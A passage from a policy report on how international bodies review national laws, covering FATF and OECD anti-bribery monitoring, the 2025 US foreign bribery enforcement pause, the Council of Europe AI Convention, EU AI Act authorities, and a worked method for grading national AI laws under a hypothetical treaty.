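These powers are weaker than the rule on revised standards. FATF checks every country in follow-up after it raises a standard, but it responds to a country weakening its own law only if somebody notices and the members choose to act. For example, the American exemption from disclosing company owners came a year after FATF had raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24. That Recommendation is not one of the six, so under the current procedures the members could have asked the United States to fix the problem but would have had no express power to require a re-rating report. A full evaluation was already due in that case, but if a country makes such a change just after its evaluation, its old rating could stand for years.

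The OECD Working Group can discuss a change in the law at any of its three yearly meetings, although it has no ratings to reopen. In January 2025 it sent a high-level mission to Peru over concerns that included changes to legislation and the independence of prosecutors. The Working Group then asked Peru for a written update by June, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). The OECD also has a public dashboard that shows which countries are under extra monitoring, including for concerns that arose outside the regular reviews.

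### The American pause on foreign bribery cases

For many years the United States brought more foreign bribery cases than any other party to the Anti-Bribery Convention. The OECD announced the country's Phase 4 report in *With its strong enforcement record, the United States confirms its leading role* (2020). According to the OECD, the Working Group adopted its conclusions on the American follow-up report in October 2022.

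According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Attorney General Pamela Bondi told the Justice Department's foreign bribery unit on 5 February 2025 to prioritise bribery that helps cartels and other transnational criminal organisations, and to shift its attention away from other cases. Five days later President Trump ordered a 180-day pause and review. Prosecutors could not begin new investigations or enforcement actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act without Bondi's specific approval, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. The administration argued that enforcement had become "overexpansive and unpredictable" and was harming American competitiveness and national security.

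The pause ended early, on 9 June 2025, when Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued new guidelines. These told prosecutors to focus on cases that:

- involve cartels or transnational criminal organisations
- do direct economic harm to identifiable American companies
- threaten national security
- show clear evidence of corrupt intent by individuals.

Richard Nephew, the US government's coordinator on global anti-corruption from 2022 to 2024, reviewed the results in Just Security's *A Year Later*. The Justice Department had ended about half of its active foreign bribery investigations and cut the number of prosecutors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases under the same Act, brought none in 2025, and its specialist unit had effectively disbanded. Nephew had opposed the pause from the start, but he wrote that focusing limited resources is not in itself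 a bad idea and that almost every new administration does it.

The Act stayed in force unchanged throughout, so a lawyer comparing it with the Convention would have reached the same conclusion before and after the president's order. The five-year limitation period still applied, so a later administration could prosecute a bribe paid in March 2025 until March 2030. Compliance officers told Nephew that this was one reason for their companies to stay careful. He doubted that it would restrain companies that take the law seriously only when they might get caught.

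### Enforcement in 2026

David Fuhr, head of the Justice Department's foreign bribery unit, told a conference in December 2025 that the department was not limiting itself to the priority areas and that its caseload had picked up in the second half of the year, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Leadership Talks FCPA, White Collar Enforcement*. Figures from the following months suggest a modest recovery at most. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports a continued "slow pace" in the second quarter of 2026, when the Justice Department mainly pursued individuals and the SEC kept closing old investigations without action. By mid-July the SEC had brought no new case under the Act that year. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was also trying to drop some high-profile prosecutions that began before Trump's second term.

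Prosecutors did win guilty pleas in the autumn. On 21 October, Charles Finkel, a former executive at the company Sicpa, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Act through a scheme in Brazil and agreed to a money judgment of $14.85 million (MLex, *Former Sicpa executive to forfeit $14.8 million after plea*). Nine days later, the Justice Department announced that Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance firm BizJet, had pleaded guilty to a similar charge. The department had announced the charges against him in 2013, but the authorities did not find him until May 2026, in Panama (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026). His plea is therefore weak evidence that new cases are being opened, though it shows that the department will still finish an old one.

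On 16 November the US Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). That law punishes foreign officials who demand or take bribes. The Anti-Bribery Convention requires countries to punish people who bribe foreign officials, so the case does little to show that the United States is meeting its treaty duty. American enforcement has shrunk considerably but has not stopped.

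### How the Working Group responded

The Working Group discussed the pause at its meeting of 11 to 14 March 2025, a month after the order. The United States gave an oral update, other parties expressed concern about how the order might affect the Convention, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. The Justice Department did not attend, according to Nephew.

The group treated some smaller countries more firmly at the same meeting. It agreed to write to ministers in Norway and Spain about slow reforms, and to invite Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting because Denmark's reports were late. Those countries had failed to act on existing recommendations or deadlines, while the American order was new and the review it called for had not finished, so the difference in treatment is not clear evidence of leniency towards a powerful member.

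Article 5 of the Convention gives the other parties a legal argument against the pause. It forbids considerations of national economic interest from influencing investigations and prosecutions, and the stated purpose of the president's order was to further "American Economic and National Security". A government can prioritize its most important cases without breaking this rule. Prioritizing cases where bribes hurt American companies is harder to justify, because prosecutors would then tend to pass over an American company that had paid a bribe to beat a foreign competitor.

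Bonucci and Daniel (2026) report in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* that by August 2026 the United States had visibly reduced both its caseload and its engagement with the Working Group. Nicola Bonucci is a former legal director of the OECD and had co-written a letter to Bondi opposing the pause, so he is not a neutral observer. But the paper's main point does not depend on one's view of American policy. The Working Group adapts its reviews to each country, and Bonucci and Daniel warn that "maturity is not permanence". If reviewers examine a country less closely because of its past record, they may miss a decline in its enforcement.

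### Noticing when enforcement stops

The American pause was easy to notice because the president signed a public order with "Pausing" in its title. A government that wanted less attention could move prosecutors to other work or leave files unopened without publishing anything. Bonucci and Daniel point out that such a decline appears in official statistics only after a delay, partly because the government itself supplies them. Old cases can also keep the number of convictions up for years after prosecutors stop opening new ones. The numbers of prosecutors and new investigations would probably give an earlier warning.

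The Working Group could build this into its next round of reviews, Phase 5. It held a consultation on the design on 24 June 2026 (OECD 2026). Bonucci and Daniel, who took part, want the group to judge countries by their current enforcement and to collect evidence from outside government throughout the cycle. Existing bodies such as Transparency International and bar associations would each name a contact to send observations to the secretariat at fixed times, for instance before each meeting. This would cost little, which matters because the Working Group's budget is tight and several countries are tired of overlapping reviews. It would also give some protection to people who fear retaliation for reporting that their government has stopped enforcing the law.

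## Which AI agreements need national laws, and who checks them today

Reviewers need an agreed international standard to compare national laws with, and very little has been agreed for AI. The first binding treaty on AI and human rights is not yet in force. The European Union has one AI law for all 27 member states, but each state must name the offices that enforce it, and most missed the deadline. Researchers have proposed a body, modelled partly on FATF, that would certify countries' regulation of AI, but governments have not set one up.

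### A treaty with 21 signatories and one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties commit to developing and using AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did in May 2026.

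The Council of Europe (2024) treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so three of the next four ratifications have to come from countries such as Norway or Ukraine.

Even quick ratifications would not lead to a review soon. If four more signatories had ratified in the first week of December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The parties would then have a year to agree on rules of procedure, and their first reports would be due by April 2029.

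The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party chooses whether to apply the Convention's main principles and obligations to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies, and can change it at any time. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the obligations to companies, the EU mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining 18 signatories had not declared a choice by October 2026.

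The treaty requires "other appropriate measures" to fit its object and purpose but does not otherwise define them. Parties may carry out the treaty through "legislative, administrative or other measures", so it does not always require a new law. A government could therefore argue that a voluntary code for its AI companies is enough. FATF would give no credit for such a code when grading technical compliance.

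The Convention also does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work on a new advanced model before its release may therefore fall outside the treaty.

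Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this looseness to the negotiations. A 2020 feasibility study had proposed, as one option, a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states to decide how to carry them out. The study argued that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Stoyanova concludes that the drafters lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. But she argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because human rights law can define what they require. That may be true in court, where a judge can examine one case at length, but it is less help to a reviewer who has to compare dozens of countries.

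### Could the parties grade each other's laws?

Each party to the Convention must report to a Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports must describe what the party has done about both public authorities and companies. The table compares the Convention's follow-up rules with what a graded review would need.

| What a graded review needs | What the Convention provides |
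|---|---|
| Information from every party | A duty to report |
| A common format | The Conference decides |
| Outside assessors | None, though the Conference may propose ways to bring in experts |
| Visits to the country | No provision |
| Regular meetings | No fixed schedule |
| Ratings | No provision |
| Consequences | Recommendations that do not bind |

The parties could set up something like the OPCW's checklist without amending the treaty. The Conference can choose the format of the reports, so it could send every party the same table and ask for the text of each law. The Council of Europe's staff, who assist the Conference, could then compare the answers. Supporters of such a table have a good argument because the rules of procedure must ensure effective follow-up, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

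Ratings would be harder to introduce because the parties have to adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so a single government could keep ratings out of them. The OECD Working Group and FATF stop a country from vetoing its own report, but the Convention has no such rule. Its text doesn't forbid ratings, however, and the Conference may make "specific recommendations" on how parties interpret and apply it.

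Vague duties would also make review harder. The article on reliability, for example, requires parties to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliable AI, and almost any policy could satisfy that. Some other duties are specific enough for a reviewer to check. A party must give people an effective way to complain to an authority when AI violates their human rights, and must have rules on documenting risks.

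A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe examined the draft in 2024 and wanted all member states to apply the full treaty to companies. It expected the reporting duty, peer pressure and the Conference's interpretations to bring progress over time. The OPCW has made slow progress even with a similar reporting duty and a much more precise checklist, which suggests that this could take a long time.

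The Convention requires each party to have an independent national body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. An international reviewer could ask these bodies what is happening in practice instead of relying entirely on the government's account. Their answers would be more useful the more freely they could criticise their governments.

### National authorities under the EU AI Act

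The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly without a national law to transpose it. But the Act relies on national offices for much of its enforcement. Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025: at least one market surveillance authority, which acts against AI systems that break the rules, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that test and certify AI systems.

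Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU* that a week before the deadline, not all states had formally designated their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps a public tracker, counted only nine states with both kinds of authority on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In at least three of the nine (Italy, Slovenia and Finland), the law naming the authorities took effect after the deadline, so by the tracker's count at most six of the 27 states met it.

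| Status in June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Like the middle categories at the OPCW and CITES, the middle group combines countries at very different stages. Spain had a working AI agency and lacked only a notifying authority. Poland's lower house had passed a bill six days before the count. In Latvia, a ministry had published a report recommending which bodies to choose. FATF gives no credit for bills and proposals, so under its rule Spain would get credit for one authority and the other eleven countries would get none.

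The parts of the Act that already apply bind companies in Brussels, but in June 2026 Belgium had no market surveillance authority to enforce them. Senegal was in a similar position when none of its courts could try Habré for torture.

States did much better at listing the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection offices, which the Act also required. All 27 have done so, and this was probably easier because most of the bodies already existed. Germany, Belgium and Spain each have 20 bodies on the EU's list, while Hungary and Latvia have one each. The number of bodies is a poor measure of how well these rights are protected, since one well-funded office may do more than 20 that have never dealt with an AI system.

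The Act lets states organise enforcement in their own way, much as functional equivalence does for bribery laws. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Either arrangement could work, but the Act also requires the authorities to be independent and impartial and to have enough money, staff and technical skill. Hungary's market surveillance authority is its Minister for Enterprise Development. A reviewer would want to know how a minister responsible for developing businesses stays impartial when an AI company breaks the rules, but the tracker does not cover such questions.

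States also had to set penalties by the same date, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's headline count covers only the authorities, so a country can be in its top group even if it hasn't adopted a scale of fines.

Sources give different counts of the countries that have designated a contact point. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight countries on the European Commission's official list in March, while the tracker's June table shows ten. Some countries may have acted between March and June, or the official list may have been out of date. The tracker is also inconsistent, because it describes Italy as the first EU state to pass a law implementing the Act but gives Denmark's law an earlier starting date.

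National offices have a smaller role in supervising the most advanced systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, directly supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A gap in Belgian or Austrian law therefore matters less for these models than for software that screens job applicants. The EU can supervise these models centrally because its members have already given it power over companies. A worldwide agreement is unlikely to start with such power, so it would have to rely much more on national laws.

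### What the Commission can do about delay

The Commission can take a late state to court under the EU's founding treaties. It first sends a formal letter, then an opinion that sets a deadline. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can bring a case before the EU's Court of Justice. Normally the court can impose a fine only if the state loses and then fails to obey the judgment, which requires a second case.

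The Commission can act faster over directives, the EU laws that states have to write into national law. If a state fails to notify the Commission of the measures it has taken to do this, the court can fine it in the first court case. Because the EU chose to make the AI Act a regulation, which binds companies directly, the Commission cannot use this route and has to use a slower one to punish states that fail to set up enforcement.

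The Commission also has gentler methods. The Act requires it to help national authorities exchange experience, and states must report to it on their authorities' money and staff. Those reports could be the start of an effectiveness review. But governments supply the information, and the Act does not provide for experts from other states to visit and check it, as FATF's assessors would.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

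The proposal closest to a FATF for AI is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, and countries would then make trade depend on the certificate. National regulators would normally remain responsible for approving individual companies and models.

The scheme would develop in stages:

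1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. Governments agree on minimum standards for advanced AI and create the new organisation.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and stop selling them specialised chips and other inputs.
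5. After some time, a country has to have these trade bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

Suppose a phone maker in a certified country buys speech software from a company in an uncertified one. Other certified countries would refuse to import the phone. The phone maker would have to find another supplier, and the software company would have a reason to press its own government for better regulation. The last stage makes this pressure more reliable because the bans would apply unless governments agreed to lift them. Usually, governments have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement.

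In the researchers' sketch, a certified country's law would require a licence to develop or deploy any model that uses more than a set amount of computation (they suggest 10²⁴ operations, adjusted over time). AI companies above a certain size and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. Because these duties are specific, a reviewer could split them into criteria far more easily than the Framework Convention's principles.

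The idea comes from three existing systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, but it cannot ground any airline. National governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet those standards.

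Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits member states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short of key standards. The researchers borrow the assessment of results from FATF, so a country would need more than good statutes to get its certificate.

To ease the burden on small states, the proposal would let a country without its own technical experts ask the new organisation to monitor its AI companies, while the country kept the power to punish them. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, which suggests that an auditing body can also organise practical help.

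### Objections to certification

The most serious difficulty that Trager and colleagues acknowledge is that the leading AI powers are rivals. These countries broadly share an interest in aviation safety, but one of them might use AI inspections to learn what its competitors' companies can do. Partly for this reason, their proposal leaves company inspections to national regulators. The organisation would still need enough information to judge whether a regulator was doing its job, so the proposal reduces the risk of spying but doesn't remove it.

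Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A government can refuse a plane permission to land, but a company can copy a trained model and send it over the internet. The phone in the earlier example might contain software from dozens of suppliers, some of which use AI tools bought from others. Customs officials could hardly trace all of it, so they would probably depend on the manufacturer's declarations.

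The threat of exclusion works only if the large markets take part. Trager and colleagues accept that if one key market left, others might follow and the scheme could weaken or collapse. This reliance on large markets also makes it hard to refuse a certificate to a country with a very large AI industry. Refusal would cut the other members off from products their own companies use, so they would be tempted to overlook weaknesses that they would not accept in a smaller country.

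The proposed governing board could add to this problem. Under the proposal, it would reserve places for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those countries might not join otherwise, but the reserved places would give them more say than others in the organisation that certifies them. FATF's rule that a country has no vote on its own report would help, though it would not stop two leading countries from judging each other leniently.

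Results would be harder to judge than in FATF's evaluations, where assessors can at least count prosecutions and read case files. If the main aim is to prevent rare disasters, a country that hasn't had one may have a good regulator or may only have been lucky. Assessors would have to rely more on intermediate evidence, such as how often the regulator inspected companies, what it found and whether it ever refused a licence.

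Trager and colleagues support the trade mechanism by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties tied to trade are more likely than others to achieve their aims. But governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. FATF's record gives more reason to expect better-written laws than better enforcement.

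The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so its rules would not apply to a model that a company builds under the direct authority of its country's military, even if the same company has to follow them for models it sells to the public.

### Later proposals

Researchers have since proposed treaties specifically about advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites the certification scheme, recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Any such treaty has to specify whether its inspectors will examine companies, national laws or both. Inspectors can audit a company to see whether it handled a particular model safely, and review the law to see whether the government could stop a company that handles one unsafely.

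The same choice arises for the Manchester Compact, which the British government proposed on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists independent checks among the subjects the compact should cover. If these are outside tests of companies' AI systems, they could be valuable but leave national laws unexamined. Britain plans to seek agreement on the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency, so other governments can still ask for the checks to cover national laws too.

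## A worked method for grading national AI laws

No international body grades national AI laws yet, so this section builds a method from parts of OPCW, OECD Working Group and FATF practice and applies it to a hypothetical treaty on advanced AI.

### A treaty with six duties

Suppose the treaty requires every member state to have laws that:

1. make developers notify a regulator before they start a very large training run, the computing process that produces an AI model
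2. make them report serious incidents, such as a model helping somebody to attack a power grid
3. let the regulator inspect developers, their data centres and their models
4. set up a regulator that is independent of the developers and of any ministry that promotes the industry
5. punish developers that break these rules
6. protect the confidential data that developers hand over.

An annex contains the numbers, and the parties can amend it by vote. It starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a "very large" run. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a similar mixture for a framework convention on AI, with a wide scope but specific obligations where states already agree. They warn that without these obligations, the convention could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions.

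Like FATF, the reviewers require the state to show that it complies, and they count only binding rules that are in force. Like the OECD, they let a state use its own concepts and wording if the result is the same.

### From duties to criteria

Reviewers need to split each duty into criteria and decide in advance what evidence would satisfy each one. For the duty to give notice, the criteria could look like this:

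| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The duty binds everyone who trains a model in the country, including universities and public bodies | The law's definition of a developer |
| It counts all the computation behind a model, even if the developer splits the run between sites | The counting rule, with the regulator's worked example of a split run |
| The notice must arrive before the run starts | A deadline in the law |
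| The notice must give the run's size, its location and the planned safety tests | The official form and the rule that makes it compulsory |
| The country can adopt a new threshold within 90 days of a change to the annex | A reference to the annex "as amended", or a minister's power to change the number |

Without the second criterion, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations into four parts of 3 × 10²⁴ and not have to notify anyone.

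Inspection powers need four criteria:

| The regulator can ... | Evidence |
|---|---|
| demand documents from developers and from the firms that rent them computing power | The power, and a penalty for refusing |
| enter offices and data centres without evidence of an offence | The power of entry, and the test a judge applies before granting a warrant |
| test models, including ones the developer has not released | A definition of "model" that covers unreleased versions |
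| bring in outside experts | A power to appoint them |

The reviewers mark each criterion on FATF's scale, from met to not met, then grade the whole duty as compliant (3 points), largely compliant (2), partially compliant (1) or non-compliant (0).

### Three invented states

State A has a detailed, 140-page statute. It meets the first four criteria on notice but fails the last, because the threshold is in the statute and only parliament can change it. The threshold still matches the treaty's, so this failure is minor for now. The statute gives the regulator no inspection powers. Reviewers look for another law that provides them and find that the police can search a company's premises, but only with evidence of a crime. State A is therefore non-compliant on inspection.

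State B's six-page statute gives a regulator broad powers, which the regulator has used to issue binding regulations. These cover notice completely but have minor gaps on four other duties. For example, the regulator can test unreleased models, but only with the developer's staff operating them. The gap on confidentiality is larger, because the secrecy rules bind the regulator's employees but not the outside experts who help them.

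State C has no AI law. Its developers have publicly promised to tell the government about large training runs and serious incidents, but they could stop doing so without breaking any law, so State C gets no points for these promises. It gets one point for its regulator because a government AI institute has its own budget and experts but no power over companies. Existing laws on trade secrets and the civil service fully protect any data that companies hand over.

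| Duty | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Incident reports | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspection powers | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent regulator | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalties | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidentiality | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 4 |

### Count, average or cap

A simple count is the number of duties on which a state has one of the top two grades. An average is the total of the state's grades divided by six and rounded to the nearest grade.

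Another way is to name some duties as critical and let a failure on any of them limit the overall grade. Notice, inspection powers and penalties are good candidates. A regulator that receives no notices doesn't know which runs to look at, one that cannot inspect has to believe what the notices say, and without penalties a developer can ignore both. The rule starts from the average and adds three limits:

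- A state that is partially compliant or worse on a critical duty can be at most partially compliant overall.
- A state that is non-compliant on two or more critical duties is non-compliant overall.
- Only a state that is compliant on all six duties gets the top grade.

| Method | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Average | 2.33, largely compliant | 2.00, largely compliant | 0.67, partially compliant |
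| Average with cap | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Non-compliant |

States A and B tie on the count, and A leads on the average. B leads only under the cap, although its law is shorter and its total is lower. The average also rates State C partially compliant, even though developers there have no duties they could break.

Giving the critical duties more weight doesn't solve the problem. If they count double, State A scores 19 out of a possible 27, an average of 2.11. If only the critical duties count, its average is 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67, which still rounds to largely compliant. Good marks on notice and penalties offset the missing inspections in the average, even though without inspections nobody can check whether a developer in State A has sent a false notice.

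The cap is the best of the three methods because it reflects this dependence between duties. FATF's assessors could reach a similar, perhaps harsher, result by judgement. But the parties to an AI treaty would include rivals with little trust in each other's experts, and agreeing on a rule before the first review would leave them less to argue about afterwards. Assessors would still need judgement to mark the criteria.

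The cap's weakness is that the choice of critical duties can decide a grade. If confidentiality were a critical duty, State B would fall to partially compliant. The parties should therefore write the list of critical duties into the treaty and publish the six separate grades next to the overall one. State A's government could then see that one amendment would raise its grade to largely compliant, and State C's government could see that it needs a statute.

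### Use in practice, before any enforcement case

A separate grade for practice is hard to give in the first years, because there may be no prosecutions or fines to examine. FATF points out that some results depend on a sequence of steps and can fail at one step even if the others work. Reviewers can use the same idea for AI and measure each step:

| Step | What reviewers could measure in the first year |
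|---|---|
| Developers send notices | Notices received, compared with an outside estimate of the number of large runs |
| The regulator reads them | The share it answers before the run starts, and how many technical posts it has filled |
| It inspects | How many inspections it made, who chose the targets and what inspectors found |
| Something changes | Cases where a developer changed its plans after an inspection |
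| Incident reports reach the right person | How long a practice report sent on a Sunday takes to reach an official who can act |

Suppose outside researchers believe that nine models released by developers in State B in one year passed the threshold, and the regulator has notices for six. The researchers may be wrong about one or two models, but the regulator should be able to explain each missing notice. If it had never noticed the gap, that would be a bad sign whatever the explanation.

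Reviewers could also test the regulator directly, as *Global Shell Games* tested company agents. Somebody posing as a start-up could describe a run split between two data centres and ask whether it requires a notice. This would be cheap and fairly harmless if the regulator agreed to the test in principle but wasn't told the date.

State C might do better on practice than on law. If its developers really do tell the institute about every large run, the reviewers should give credit for that and could rate the country's practice moderate. Together, the two grades would accurately describe a country where things are currently going reasonably well but nobody could stop them from getting worse.

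### Thresholds that date

A computing threshold can become too high or too low as technology changes. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After six years, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.4 × 10²², a 729-fold reduction. An unchanged law would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. Meanwhile, cheaper chips could push many routine runs over the same threshold and overwhelm the regulator with notices about harmless models.

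The parties would have to revise the threshold even if the assumed rate is too high or too low. The method includes the updating clause as a criterion because whether a country can update its threshold should matter more to reviewers than the current figure. If the parties changed the annex and State A's parliament took two years to follow, the minor gap in State A's law would become a serious one.

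It would also help to require developers to notify the regulator if a model of any size passed set tests of ability, for example on designing pathogens. Because a developer learns the results only after training the model, this requirement can supplement the computing threshold but not replace it.

### Provinces, countries without developers, and rivals

In some federations, provinces make the relevant laws. An average across provinces would be badly misleading if nine of ten had good AI laws but the tenth had no AI laws and all the large data centres. Weighting the provinces by their data centres helps, but a developer can move a training run to any province with enough chips and electricity. The country should therefore get the lowest grade of any province where a large run is possible. The national government could raise that grade by passing a law that sets minimum standards for the whole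 country, if the constitution allows it.

Countries with no AI developers need a shorter list of requirements, like the one the OPCW has for members without declarable chemical plants. Every state would need the notice duty, a penalty for breaking it and a named office to receive notices, so that a developer could not escape the treaty by moving there. The remaining duties would apply once someone asked for permission to build a data centre large enough for a notifiable run, because waiting until the centre opened would leave too little time to pass a law.

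The few states that host the leading developers are the hardest case. If 97 of 100 parties were largely compliant, but the three non-compliant parties hosted 95 per cent of large training runs, the treaty would appear successful even though good laws covered at most 5 per cent of those runs. The reviewers should publish both the share of parties that comply and the share of large training runs that good laws cover.

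These states are also rivals, so they may want to grade each other harshly or trade leniency. Experts from countries without leading developers should therefore do the assessments. FATF's consensus rule for adoption suits rivals better than the Working Group's, because no single rival or ally can change the assessors' grade. A leading AI power could still reject a bad grade or leave the treaty.

### When to review again

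FATF's six-year cycle is short by its own standards, but a country reviewed in late 2020 and again in late 2026 would have gone unreviewed for almost the entire period in which chatbots became widely used, following OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Repeating full evaluations much more often would be impractical. At up to 18 months for each one, officials on a two-year cycle would spend three-quarters of their time under review. A better plan is to keep the six-year cycle for visits, check the legal texts on paper every two years, and start a short extra review when certain events occur:

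| Event | What reviewers re-examine |
|---|---|
| The parties change the threshold | Whether national law has followed within 90 days |
| A parliament, court or government weakens a rule or pauses enforcement | The affected criteria |
| A serious incident involves a model from the country | Incident reports, inspections and the regulator's response |
| The regulator loses a third of its technical staff or budget in a year, or its head is dismissed | Independence and practice |
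| Notices fall well short of outside estimates for a year | Notice and practice |
| A country without developers receives plans for a large data centre | The duties that now apply |

The United States paused foreign bribery cases without changing the statute, which is a reason to include the second event. The staffing trigger covers a government that reduces enforcement without announcing it.

Rivals could use extra reviews to harass each other. To limit this, the secretariat should start these reviews when a listed event occurs, without a vote. Each review should cover only the affected criteria and finish within about 90 days. The parties would also need a way to review the treaty itself, since a new kind of AI system might make all six duties inadequate in every country.

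### Software that compares laws

Reading the laws of a hundred countries every two years is a lot of work. The European Commission faces a similar task when it checks whether member states have transposed EU directives. *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law* (Sartor and Dal Pont, 2025) reproduces auditors' figures on the delays. In 2023, 72 per cent of the cases about states failing to notify their national measures took longer than the one-year target. Informal talks with governments about suspected breaches lasted 28.4 months on average. Software could speed up the reading, but it probably wouldn't shorten the negotiations.

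Early programs tried only to find the national provisions that corresponded to a directive. *A Text Similarity Approach for Automated Transposition Detection of European Union Directives*, by Nanda, Di Caro and Boella, presented this as an alternative to slow and expensive manual checks. According to *Unsupervised and supervised text similarity systems*, that first test covered five directives and the matching Irish and British laws. The best method simply compared the words in two texts and gave rare words more weight. It could find the right clause but not check whether the clause did what the directive required.

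Large language models can attempt the second task too. Audrito, Spada and colleagues used one to compare the EU's rules on the European arrest warrant with the laws of France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain (*Towards semi-automating European legislative harmonisation analysis*, 2025). A legal expert first extracted 198 concepts from the EU text. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then searched each country's law for each concept and labelled it an exact match, a partial match or absent. The researchers checked 200 of the results by hand.

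The model found the right passage in 99.5 per cent of cases, but it chose the right label in only 75.5 per cent. Almost all of the errors involved partial matches:

| The model's label | Times used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Partial match | 67 | 22 (33%) |
| Absent | 29 | 28 (97%) |

Most of the mistakes were false alarms. For example, the model flagged a Portuguese clause about "expenses incurred in the national territory" because the EU text refers to the expenses of the "executing member state", but the difference has no legal effect. The model also flagged a real difference, which is that Portuguese law does not let a person withdraw consent to surrender, while the EU text allows for withdrawal.

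This pattern of errors is useful to a reviewer because a missed gap can leave a bad law with a good grade, while a false alarm only takes time to check. A reviewer who checked only the 96 partial or absent labels would skip more than half of the reading and miss problems in at most three of the 104 exact matches.

The test was easier than a treaty review would be, because Audrito and colleagues used official English translations, left out court decisions, and started from tables in which experts had already paired the EU articles with national ones. But the model dates from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, so its error rate is probably out of date.

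Even with a better model, a reviewer should be careful about assuming that laws with a similar structure lead to the same results. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine formal versions of ten EU provisions, all written by language models as rules that a computer can apply to a case. Versions with a similar structure did not reliably give the same results, and some of the differences matched disputes among legal commentators. This supports the OECD's approach of judging a law by its results. Software could search for cases that would have different outcomes under the treaty and a national law, such as one where a developer does half of a training run abroad, and a lawyer could then check each case.

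That study gave its models single articles without the definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the same law. A treaty reviewer would need to give the software the whole law and any other laws that might fill a gap. Otherwise the software could make the same mistake as someone who reads the French chemical weapons act without the penal code.

State B would be particularly difficult because most of its rules are in regulations. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) describes a set of questions designed to catch confusion between statutes and regulations. One question is which article of Saudi Arabia's data protection law sets a 72-hour deadline. No article does, because the deadline is in the implementing regulations. A tool that invented an article number could credit a statute with a rule it does not contain.

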